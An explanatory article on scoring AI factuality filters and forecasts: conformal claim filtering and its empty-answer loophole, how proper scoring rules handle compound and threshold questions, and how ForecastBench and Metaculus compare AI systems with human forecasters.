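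The method requires the new question and the calibration questions to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A threshold set on questions about famous people may fail on questions about obscure people. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested the method on answers that draw on retrieved documents and found it was not robust when the questions changed or the documents included distracting material. The labels on the calibration claims must also be correct, and the model that merges the surviving claims must not add or drop anything.

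Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee is an average over questions and over possible calibration sets. A method could meet an 80% target by getting 95% of answers correct on easy questions and 65% on hard ones. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, which used about 25 answers for calibration, the share of correct answers typically varied by about 9 points from one calibration set to another.

### Deleted claims and empty answers

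Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three datasets, labelling the claims themselves. Without filtering, between 25% and 30% of the biographies were free of errors. Raising that share to about 80% required deleting roughly half of the claims. For questions people had typed into Google, raising the share of error-free answers by about 15 points required deleting a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, a similar gain required deleting about a tenth.

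The claims left after filtering may be correct but much less useful. One GPT-4 answer listed four people called John Estes, with a note that it was unclear which one the user meant. After filtering, the answer described only the blues guitarist. A weaker guarantee, that at least a chosen share of the remaining claims is true, preserved little more of the text in these tests.

An empty answer satisfies the guarantee too, since it contains no false claims. This loophole matters a great deal in two studies of systems that search for evidence in several steps, where one search may determine what to look for next. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, score each claim with

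*R*(*c*) = max over documents *d* of [sim(*x*, *d*) × sim(*c*, *d*)],

or zero if that is negative. Here *x* is the question, *c* is the claim, and "sim" measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A claim scores highly if it resembles a document that also resembles the question.

With a target of 95%, between 95.8% and 97.2% of responses contained no unsupported claim, compared with 56% to 76% before filtering. But only 10% to 51% of responses still contained any claims at all. The two figures are connected by

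*P*(no unsupported claim) = 1 − *P*(*N*) + *P*(*N*) × *P*(no unsupported claim | *N*),

where *N* means that the response is not empty. If nine responses in ten are empty, the overall rate is at least 90% however bad the others are.

In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (October 2026), Rehman and Yeh repeated the test with an AI agent that decides whether to search again. The table gives results from both studies at the 95% target.

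| Model and questions | Responses not empty | Claims kept | Non-empty responses with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fixed search procedure* | | | |
| GPT-4o mini, HotpotQA | 11% | 5% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini, Natural Questions | 10% | 4% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini, TriviaQA | 48% | 31% | 95% |
| *Search by an agent* | | | |
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
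| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |

Of the answers the filtered GPT-4o mini system returned to Natural Questions queries, 72% had no unsupported claims, despite the 95% target. The newer system did better, but it used a different model, search procedure and claim-labelling model, so the table can't show which change was responsible. In both studies, the model that wrote the answers also judged whether the claims were supported.

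Some of the deletion happened because the experiments were small. Each run used 30 answers for calibration, and at a 95% target, 31 × 0.95 rounds up to 30. This set the threshold at the score of the highest-scoring false claim in the calibration set, so one confident error could delete most of the new answers. With a few hundred calibration answers, the threshold wouldn't depend on the worst case alone. Lowering the target to 90% also helps, and left between 32% and 78% of the responses in the first study non-empty.

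With better scores, filtering would remove even fewer true claims, because fewer of them would score below the false ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* reports that small models trained to judge whether one text implies another separated true claims from false ones better than language models asked to state their confidence, and used far less computation.

### Claims that depend on other claims

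The conformal guarantee allows for errors that occur together, but it treats each claim as true or false by itself. In an argument, a step may make sense only because of the steps before it. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of the proof that √2 is irrational, where "*p*² is even" is justified only if the earlier step "*p*² = 2*q*²" is still there. A filter that deletes the earlier step but keeps the later one leaves a gap in the proof.

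Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, raise this objection and propose a stricter standard. A list of claims is coherently factual if each can be deduced from the claims before it, the question and an agreed body of knowledge. They don't define "deduced" formally, because a step obvious to a mathematician may not be to a schoolchild.

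To apply the standard, GPT-4o draws a graph of the answer, with arrows from each claim to the claims that rely on it. For each possible threshold, the filter removes the claims that are too risky, then any claim that relies on a removed claim. Conformal prediction then chooses the threshold as before, except that people judge whether the remaining claims form a sound argument. The guaranteed minimum rate of sound arguments holds even if the graphs are poor, provided that people judge the filtered arguments directly. But poor graphs can make the filter remove claims needlessly. If a claim follows from either of two earlier claims but the graph shows it relying on both, the filter removes it whenever it removes either one.

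On competition mathematics problems, about 90% of the filtered answers were coherently factual, and the filter kept close to 80% of the claims. Judged by the same standard, the original method fell short of its targets. A simpler repair, which runs the original filter and then deletes any claims left without support, produced sound arguments but removed more claims than the target required.

Coherence also made the filtered answers more useful as a starting point. GPT models got 28% of the problems wrong at first. At a target of 95%, their error rate fell to 10% when they filled in the gaps in a coherently filtered answer, and to 26% when the answer was filtered with the original method. However, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer at a target of 90%, the same share as with the original method.

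*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) applies similar graphs to scientific writing. Rubin-Toles and colleagues found that GPT-4o struggled to draw graphs for long chains of reasoning and that its graphs for biographies were nonsensical, with claims that depended on each other in circles. The original method is the more natural choice for biographies, since most facts in a biography don't follow from one another.

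## How scoring rules treat compound forecasts

Events in a forecast can depend on each other. For example, a forecaster may think that the government will probably fall before March and that its fall would help the opposition win the election. Tournament organizers can ask about these events in one question or in several. Standard scoring rules reward honest probabilities either way, but the choice changes forecasters' scores and sometimes who wins the tournament.

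### Why honest probabilities score best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier became the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play", according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

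To see why his rule works, suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. The expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 0.6 expects a score of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.28 for reporting 0.8.

The log score, which dates to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, is also strictly proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so lower is again better. A probability of 0.8 for an event that happens scores −log 0.8, or 0.223 with natural logarithms.

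Some reasonable-looking scoring rules are not proper. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives the example of a rule that awards points equal to the probability given to the correct outcome. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.8 probability and reports 0.8 expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points. Reporting 1 instead raises the expected score to 0.8, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

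Proper scoring rules guarantee honest forecasts only from people who want the best expected score. Sempere and Lawsen point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that paying only the top few places in a tournament can still encourage forecasters to distort their probabilities.

### Four ways to ask about two events

Let A mean that the government falls before March, and B that the opposition wins. A forecaster gives A a probability of 0.8. She gives B a probability of 0.75 if A happens and 0.5 if it doesn't. Her probability for both is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and her overall probability for B is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7.

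A tournament could put this to her in four formats:

- **One yes-or-no question.** Will A and B both happen? She answers 0.6.
- **Separate questions.** Will A happen? Will B happen? She answers 0.8 and 0.7.
- **Steps.** Will A happen? If it does, will B? She answers 0.8 and 0.75, and the question about B is cancelled if A doesn't happen.
- **All combinations.** How likely are both, only A, only B and neither? She answers 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

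ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, includes questions that combine two events. The table shows the forecaster's total log score in each format.

| What happens | One question | Separate questions | Steps | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Only A | 0.916 | 1.427 | 1.609 | 1.609 |
| Only B | 0.916 | 1.966 | 1.609 | 2.303 |
| Neither | 0.916 | 2.813 | 1.609 | 2.303 |

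Three formats agree when both events happen, because of the chain rule of probability:

*P*(A and B) = *P*(A) × *P*(B given A).

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so

−log *P*(A and B) = −log *P*(A) − log *P*(B given A).

With her numbers, 0.511 = 0.223 + 0.288. The same argument applies when only A happens. The scores for the two steps are then 0.223 (−log 0.8) for A and 1.386 (−log 0.25) for the opposition's defeat. They add up to 1.609, which equals −log 0.2, the score for the exact combination "A but not B".

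The penalty on the single question is only 0.916 in this case because that question groups all the ways of failing together. She gave 0.4 to "not both", and −log 0.4 is 0.916. The other 0.693 comes from how she divided that 0.4. She gave half of it to the case in which only A happens, and −log 0.5 is 0.693. A tournament that uses only the single question never tests whether she knew how the prediction was likely to fail.

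If A doesn't happen, scoring the steps gives a lower penalty than scoring the full set of combinations, because the forecaster never had to say what she expected of the election in that case. Asking her about B if A doesn't happen would add −log 0.5 = 0.693 and bring the total to 2.303.

Scoring the two events separately ignores the connection between them. Probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B are compatible with any probability from 0.5 to 0.7 that both happen. When both happen, the two scores add up to 0.580, which is −log 0.56, the same score as a joint forecast that treats the events as independent and multiplies 0.8 by 0.7. The forecaster therefore gets no credit for seeing that the government's fall would help the opposition.

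Asking about every combination of two events captures everything a forecaster believes about them, but this quickly becomes impractical as events are added, since ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 combinations. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proposes a shared forecast over all the combinations, in which people change only the parts they think they can improve. Funding rewards for all the combinations costs no more than funding them for the individual events alone, though the computation can become very hard.

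### Brier scores for the whole and for the steps

Brier scores don't follow the chain rule, so splitting a compound forecast into steps can change its total score. Suppose a forecaster gives event A a probability of 0.8 and event B a probability of 0.75 if A happens, which implies a probability of 0.6 that both happen. If both happen, she scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 on the single question, but 0.04 + 0.0625 = 0.1025 on the two steps. If only A happens, she scores 0.36 on the single question and 0.04 + 0.5625 = 0.6025 on the steps.

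This matters because it can change forecasters' scores differently. Smith and Bickel (2020), in *Additive Scoring Rules for Discrete Sample Spaces*, show that under some common rules, the ranking of forecasters can depend on whether a tournament scores the joint forecast or its parts. Ruth, the forecaster above, competes with Sam, who gives A a probability of 0.95 and B given A 0.65, and therefore gives both events 0.6175. Both events happen.

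| Score | Ruth | Sam | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, one question | 0.160 | 0.146 | Sam |
| Brier, steps | 0.1025 | 0.125 | Ruth |
| Log, one question | 0.511 | 0.482 | Sam |
| Log, steps | 0.511 | 0.482 | Sam |

Sam gave the actual outcome a higher probability than Ruth did, but Ruth has the better Brier score for the steps. Squaring penalises one large error more than two moderate ones, and Sam's probability for B was 0.35 too low.

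Smith and Bickel prove that the log score is the only strictly proper rule for which the joint score always equals the score for one event plus the score for the other given the first. This guarantees the same ranking in both formats only when they ask for the same information. If only A happens, Ruth beats Sam on the single question of whether both events happen, by 0.916 to 0.961 (lower is better), because she gave "not both" a higher probability. Sam wins when the events are scored in steps, by 1.101 to 1.609, because he gave "A but not B" a probability of 0.3325 and she gave it 0.2. A tournament organiser who cares which part of a prediction fails therefore needs to ask about the parts, even with the log score.

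Hanson finds that the log score has a related advantage for his shared forecasts, which is that a bet on the probability of B given A leaves the probability of A unchanged. Anyone may change the current forecast, and is paid the amount by which its score improves or charged the amount by which it worsens. Suppose the forecast starts with Ruth's probabilities, and a trader who knows only about elections raises the probability of B given A from 0.75 to 0.9, in a bet that is cancelled if A doesn't happen. Under the log rule, the probability of A stays at 0.8. Under the quadratic rule, the family that includes the Brier score, the same kind of bet lowers it to about 0.74, although the trader has expressed no view on the government. Hanson proves that with three or more possible outcomes, only log rules avoid this side effect.

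The log score's drawback is that its penalty has no upper limit. If an event happens, the penalty is 4.6 for a forecast that gave it a probability of 0.01 and infinite for one that gave it zero, whereas a Brier score for a yes-or-no question can't exceed 1. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, wanted limits in both directions for a training program, so that one terrible prediction wouldn't make the rest of a user's work irrelevant. Organizers of a tournament with few questions have the same reason to prefer the Brier score, but their results will then depend on how they split the questions.

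### Weights and honest reporting

A tournament can give some questions more weight than others without encouraging dishonesty, provided that it fixes the weights in advance. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the expected total is

*w*₁ × (expected score on question 1) + *w*₂ × (expected score on question 2).

An honest report minimises each expected score, and multiplying a score by a positive number doesn't change which report minimises it. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general result that a sum of proper rules is proper.

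The weights on the steps can still change which forecaster scores better. When both events happen, Ruth's Brier scores on the steps are 0.04 and 0.0625, and Sam's are 0.0025 and 0.1225. Ruth leads with equal weights. If the question about the government counts double, Ruth's total is 0.1425 and Sam's is 0.1275, so Sam leads. Under the log score, the step scores no longer add up to the score for the combination that occurred if the weights are unequal. For example, counting the government question twice would give Ruth a total of 0.734, which is not her score for that combination.

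A scoring rule can reward dishonest forecasts if a question's weight depends on its own outcome. Suppose a question counts double when the event happens. Under the Brier score, the best report for someone who believes the probability is *q* is then 2*q*/(1 + *q*), or 0.67 for someone who believes 0.5. Scoring A first, and then B only if A happens, avoids this problem because the weight on B depends on A's outcome, not B's. The best report for B is still the forecaster's honest probability of B given A.

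An outcome-dependent weight can be hard to spot. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe the scoring of ACE, a four-year geopolitical tournament sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Competitors updated their forecasts daily. The organisers averaged each question's daily Brier scores, then averaged across questions, so a question open for months counted no more than one open for a week.

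This sounds neutral, but some questions closed early if the event happened. Suppose a conflict either breaks out on day 10, which closes the question, or never does, which leaves it open for 100 days. A forecaster who thinks conflict has a 10% chance reports *p* for the first ten days and zero after that. If conflict breaks out, her average score is (1 − *p*)². If it doesn't, the ten early days are only a tenth of the total, so her average is 0.1*p*². The expected score is

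0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × 0.1*p*²,

which is lowest when *p* is about 0.53. She believes 10% and should report 53%. The example is extreme, but it shows how an averaging rule can undo the honesty of the rule it averages.

### Several thresholds, one mistake

Tournament questions often cover several thresholds for one quantity. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 that a price will pass 50, 60 and 70, and the price turns out to be 45. It passes none of the thresholds, so the forecasts get Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49, or 1.94 in total.

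Someone counting results would record three confident failures, but the forecaster made one mistake, expecting too high a price. The answers depend on each other, because a price that doesn't pass 50 can't pass 60. Treating them as three independent tests would exaggerate both the size of the error and the strength of the evidence about the forecaster's skill. If the price had been 75, one good judgement would have counted as three successes.

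The log score can measure this repetition. The penalties on the three questions add up to 2.303 + 1.609 + 1.204 = 5.116. A single question about which range the price will fall in would give a penalty of −log 0.1 = 2.303, because the same beliefs imply a probability of 0.1 for a price of 50 or less. Asking in steps also gives 2.303, because the questions about 60 and 70 are cancelled if the price doesn't pass 50.

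The scoring of each threshold question is still proper, so the forecaster has no reason to misreport a probability. But if a tournament adds the scores for three questions about the price to the score for one about an election, the price accounts for three quarters of the total weight. Organisers can correct this by dividing the weight of each threshold question by three, as long as they do so in advance.

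### Credit for near misses

Dividing by the number of thresholds turns the three Brier scores into a ranked probability score, a measure for outcomes that have a natural order. In the form that Merkle and Hartman use, a question with *M* ordered ranges has the score

1/(*M* − 1) × Σ (*F*ₘ − *D*ₘ)²,

where the sum runs over the *M* − 1 boundaries between ranges. *F*ₘ is the probability that the forecaster gave to range *m* and all lower ones, and *D*ₘ is 1 if the outcome fell in one of them and 0 if not. For the price forecast, *F* is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and *D* is 1 each time, so the score is (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49)/3 = 0.647.

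The apparent triple counting of a mistake measures how far off the forecast was. The table compares that forecast with another that also gave 0.1 to the correct range but predicted a price between 50 and 60. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all four ranges.

| | High forecast | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or less (correct) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Above 50, up to 60 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Above 60, up to 70 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
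| Above 70 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| *Log score* | *2.303* | *2.303* |
| *Brier score over the ranges* | *1.32* | *1.32* |
| *Ranked probability score* | *0.647* | *0.287* |

Only the ranked probability score distinguishes the two. It is an average of proper scores, so it doesn't weaken the incentive to be honest. A forecaster who expects a price above 70 can't improve her expected score by moving probability towards the middle.

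Researchers disagree about whether near misses deserve credit. Gneiting and Raftery quote the statistician José Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability given to a small interval around the true value, but they note that atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that consider how far the forecast was from the true value. The right choice depends on how people will use the forecast. A forecast of a winning lottery number is worthless if it is off by one, but someone deciding how much grain to store loses less from a slightly wrong forecast than from a very wrong one.

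The score also depends on the choice of thresholds. If the organisers added the questions of whether the price would pass 10, 20 and 30, and both forecasters were certain that it would, the high forecast's score would fall from 0.647 to 1.94/6 = 0.323, even though the forecast of the price would be no better. The three easy thresholds dilute the error, much as "Turing was born" dilutes the error about Manchester.

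The continuous ranked probability score avoids choosing thresholds by using all of them. It adds up the Brier scores at every possible value:

∫ (*F*(*y*) − **1**{*y* ≥ *x*})² d*y*,

where *x* is the actual value, *F*(*y*) is the probability given to values up to *y*, and **1**{*y* ≥ *x*} is 1 if *y* is at least *x* and 0 if not. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the result is in the same units as the quantity itself, and that for a forecast of a single number it is simply the distance from the truth. A flat prediction of 75 when the price is 45 scores 30.

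Units cause difficulties when a tournament averages scores over different quantities. An error of 30 on a price in dollars becomes 3,000 if the question uses cents, and could then dominate the average. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) shows that ranking models by their average continuous ranked probability scores can give unintuitive results, and proposes a way to standardise scores that keeps them proper.

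### Credit decided after the outcome

A judge who knows the result can give credit for a near miss. If a forecaster predicts that the government will fall and the opposition will win, but only the first happens, the judge may feel that the forecast was half right and score the outcome as 0.5 instead of 0.

When everyone knows beforehand that A alone earns half credit, the best report changes. Ruth thinks there is a 0.6 probability that both events happen and a 0.2 probability that only A does, so she expects an average outcome value of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. Under the Brier score, she should report 0.7, even though she gives both events happening only a 60% chance. If B alone also earns half credit, she should report 0.75, the average of her probabilities for A and B. The half-credit rule is then a proper way to elicit the share of the prediction she expects to come true, but anyone who reads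 her answer as the probability of both events will be misled.

If the judge decides what counts as close enough only after the outcome is known, forecasters have to guess that standard, and their forecasts will partly reflect those guesses. The judge may also be more generous to a favoured forecaster or a well-written argument. The ranked probability score avoids both problems because the order of the ranges is fixed in advance and credit depends on the probability the forecaster gave each range.

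Forecasts are easiest to score generously when their wording is vague. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012) predicts that forecasters will remember "fair chance" as a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it didn't. If a judge reads the phrase as 0.7 when the event happens and 0.3 when it doesn't, the Brier score is 0.09 either way. A forecaster who said 0.5 about the same events would score 0.25 and seem much less skilled than the one who said "fair chance".

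## Compound questions in AI forecasting benchmarks and tournaments

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI systems on future events and compares them with human forecasters. In its original form, half of its questions covered two events at once and required a probability for every combination of outcomes. No human forecaster ever answered these compound questions, but including them made the gap between humans and AI systems look much wider.

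### Half the questions and most of the forecasts

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark with a new set of 1,000 questions every two weeks. The market questions came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Software generated the dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics and weather records, using templates like "Will this figure be higher on a given date than it is today?"

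A single market question required one forecast, while a single dataset question required eight, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. For a pair of questions, the model had to estimate the probability that both events would happen, only the first, only the second, or neither, so a pair required four times as many forecasts as a single question of the same type. The team's conference slides, ForecastBench (2025), give the number of questions of each type.

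| Type of question | Questions | Forecasts for each | Total forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, market | 250 | 1 | 250 |
| Pair, market | 250 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Single, dataset | 250 | 8 | 2,000 |
| Pair, dataset | 250 | 32 | 8,000 |

Pairs were half of the questions but 80% of the forecasts, and they reused the events in the single questions. With 500 pairs and 500 single questions, each event appeared in two pairs on average, so misjudging one market event could make nine forecasts less accurate.

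### Human scores on questions that no human answered

For the human comparison, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, answered questions from a set of 200 in July 2024. The set contained only single questions because expert time is expensive, so Karger and colleagues calculated human forecasts for the pairs by assuming the two events were independent and multiplying their probabilities.

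The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column is an estimate calculated from the other published figures.

| | Single questions | Singles and pairs | Pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 | 0.076 | 0.070 |
| General public | 0.121 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.133 |
| GPT-4o | 0.137 | 0.130 | 0.127 |

Without pairs, the best model was 0.026 behind the superforecasters. With pairs, the best model was 0.054 behind, about twice as far.

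The human scores improved partly because low Brier scores are easier to get on pairs. A forecaster who knows nothing can guarantee a score of 0.25 on a single question by answering 50%, and an average of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4 = 0.1875 on a pair by giving each of the four combinations 25%.

By that standard, GPT-4o did very badly on the dataset pairs. Its published scores imply about 0.179 on them, barely better than forecasting 25% for every pair, while the public's imply about 0.108. On single dataset questions, however, GPT-4o scored 0.161, not far from the public's 0.153. If Karger and colleagues had multiplied GPT-4o's forecasts on single questions, as they did for the humans, it would probably have come close to the public on pairs too. Most of its trouble with pairs therefore seems to have come from handling the compound format rather than from knowing less about the events.

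Karger and colleagues think the human figures understate people's accuracy, because people answering the pairs directly could have allowed for connections between events. One of their sample pairs concerns the temperature at two French weather stations, which surely tend to rise and fall together. But people asked about combinations also make mistakes that multiplying separate forecasts avoids, such as rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone. The 0.076 figure was calculated from superforecasters' forecasts of single events, so nobody knows how they would have done if asked about the pairs directly.

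### The benchmark without pairs

ForecastBench appears to have dropped the pairs by October 2025. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger announced a redesigned benchmark with 250 market and 250 dataset questions in each round, and did not mention pairs.

AI systems have likely since caught up with superforecasters on the remaining questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The confidence intervals were wide, and the Institute considers parity better supported than an AI lead.

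The human forecasts in this comparison still date from July 2024. Superforecasters and current systems have answered different questions, so the benchmark has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares constantly improving systems with old forecasts from people who worked largely alone. The objection about working alone is only partly fair, since participants could see and discuss one another's forecasts for about half of the nine days. The objection about old forecasts is harder to answer without new human forecasts, which the Institute planned to collect in autumn 2026.

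Metaculus's tournaments avoid the problem by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season, and their results support the same conclusion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

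None of this shows how well the new systems handle events that depend on each other. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI. His example is how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chances of a stock market crash. An answer needs two probabilities for a crash, one if the Democrats win and one if they lose. Only one of those outcomes will happen, so no one can ever directly score the difference between the two probabilities.

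### Checking answers against each other

Some mistakes in compound forecasts can be detected without waiting months for the outcome. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) do this by measuring how well a forecaster's answers to logically related questions agree.

The tests come from the rules of probability. Ruth, from the earlier example, gave a probability of 0.8 that the government would fall (A), 0.7 that the opposition would win (B), and 0.6 that both would happen.

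| Question | What consistency requires | With Ruth's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | At most the smaller of *P*(A) and *P*(B), and at least *P*(A) + *P*(B) − 1 | Between 0.5 and 0.7 |
| A or B | *P*(A) + *P*(B) − *P*(A and B) | 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.9 |
| B, if A happens | *P*(A and B) / *P*(A) | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 |

One measure of a violation's size is the risk-free profit a trader could make from it, using the model's probabilities as prices. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B given A 0.75, but gives both events together 0.7 instead of 0.6. The trader sells a ticket for 0.70 that pays 1 if both events happen. She then spends 0.60 on A at a price of 0.8, which returns 0.75 if A happens, and stakes that 0.75 on B at a price of 0.75, which returns 1 if B also happens. If both happen, her winnings cover the ticket, and otherwise she owes nothing on it, so she keeps 0.10 either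 way.

ForecastBench's original design would have allowed such consistency checks, because models forecast each event both alone and in pairs. For each pair, models gave probabilities for four outcomes: both events happen, only the first, only the second, or neither. The probabilities for "both" and "only the first" should add up to the model's separate forecast for the first event, and all four should add up to 1. The benchmark's own defaults broke the second rule, because it filled in 0.5 for every missing dataset forecast. A pair with all four forecasts missing therefore had probabilities that added up to 2.

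A forecast can pass the consistency checks and still be poor. A forecaster who assigns 0.5 to A, 0.5 to B, 0.25 to both and 0.75 to at least one is consistent, but may know nothing about either event. A developer could add a program that adjusts a model's answers until they are consistent. This would remove the trader's profit and might improve the forecasts a little, but it wouldn't add any knowledge of how the events are connected. Consistency checks are most useful for finding bad forecasters early, particularly on questions that will take years to resolve.

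### Forecasting by parts

A forecaster can also split a question into subquestions to answer it better, without changing how the answer is scored. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, found in 2026 that working through subquestions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. In 2025, Bastani and colleagues measured progress of 0.016 a year. At that rate, the 0.009 gain equals about seven months of progress, though the two figures come from different questions. Cassi AI's system also generates subquestions, but it combines them with searches and several models, so its high ranking doesn't show how much the subquestions help.

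Earlier attempts were less successful. Superforecasters wrote prompts for the original ForecastBench in which models had to come up with two or three related statements, estimate the probability of the main event if each statement were true, and then give a final forecast. Given the same news articles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.140 and 0.143 with two of these prompts, and 0.139 with a simpler prompt that required arguments on both sides.

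The prompts left out part of the calculation, which may be one reason they didn't help. Ruth's 0.7 for the opposition depended on the chance that the government would fall, and on the opposition's chances both if it fell and if it didn't. The prompts covered only the equivalent of the opposition's chances if the government fell, so a model could not calculate how far to move its forecast.

### Weighting the questions

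The organiser's choice of weights directly affects the score. ForecastBench averages the dataset scores and the market scores separately, then takes the mean of the two averages. In the first human comparison, 422 dataset forecasts and 76 market forecasts could be scored against an outcome or a current market price, so each market forecast had 5.6 times as much weight as each dataset forecast. The last column below shows the results if every forecast had equal weight.

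| | Dataset | Market | Equal halves | Equal forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.111 |
| General public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 | 0.143 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 | 0.133 |

The public scored slightly higher than Claude when the two halves were weighted equally. If each forecast had counted equally, Claude would have been clearly ahead, because it did better on the dataset questions, which were more numerous.

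There is a good case for giving market and dataset questions equal weight. The Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like forecasting, since they often require judgement about unusual events, while looking up past figures helps with dataset questions. Counting every forecast equally would also make the result depend on how many dates each question has. But with equal weights, half of the overall score can depend on a few events. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, and these counted as much as 521 dataset forecasts.

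Forecasts for several dates overlap, much as several thresholds for one price do. When *m* forecasts have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is about as reliable as that of

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Four dates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 forecasts. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical tests ignore correlation between questions and could therefore overstate the differences between forecasters, although they expect their wide range of topics to limit the problem.

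Metaculus ranks the bots in its tournaments by the sum of their peer scores, which compare each forecast with those of the other entrants. In spring 2026, Preseen-Chestnut and Preseen-Atlas averaged almost the same score per question (18.26 and 18.25), but Atlas finished second and Chestnut fifth because Atlas had answered about 60 more questions. FutureSearch's bot had one of the five best averages but finished 41st because it had answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Ranking by the sum stops bots from winning through luck on a handful of questions and encourages them to answer more, but it doesn't correct for overlap between questions.

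### Extreme bets on related questions

Related questions also make it easier to win a ranking by gambling. Suppose a tournament has ten questions, and every forecaster knows that each event has a 70% chance of happening. An honest forecaster answers 70% every time, and a gambler answers 100%. The honest forecaster scores 0.09 on events that happen and 0.49 on those that don't, while the gambler scores 0 and 1 (lower is better). The gambler gets the better total score only if at least nine of the ten events happen.

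| | Honest forecaster | Gambler |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Chance of winning, ten independent events | 85% | 15% |
| Chance of winning, all ten turn on one election | 30% | 70% |

The gambler's expected Brier score is worse in both cases, but when a single election settles every question, the gambler wins 70% of the time. The effect is stronger in a large field, because honest forecasters with similar views will have similar scores and the gambler will finish either above or below all of them. Someone who can enter two systems can bet on opposite outcomes, ensuring that one of them does extremely well.

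Converting the scores can make gambling more attractive still. ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100%,

so that always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. A reader pointed out that on a single question this rewards the forecast's plain distance from the outcome, which is not a proper score. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error but explained that the benchmark's ranking is unaffected. The index does put a given set of average Brier scores in the same order as before. But ten questions that turn on one election behave like a single question, and there the gambler expects an index of 70 and the honest forecaster 58. With ten independent events, the honest forecaster is ahead again, by about 55 to 47.

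The best protection is a large number of unrelated questions. ForecastBench draws equal numbers of questions from its sources and tries to balance the topics within each. It also waits 50 days before ranking a new system so that more questions can resolve. Prize organisers can reduce the temptation further by paying in proportion to scores instead of rewarding only the top places.

### Copying the market price

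A forecaster can also do well by copying market prices. In the main ForecastBench ranking, the prompt for a market question includes the market's price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, then the best model, submitted exactly that price for 26 of 122 questions, and that its forecasts across all the questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices.

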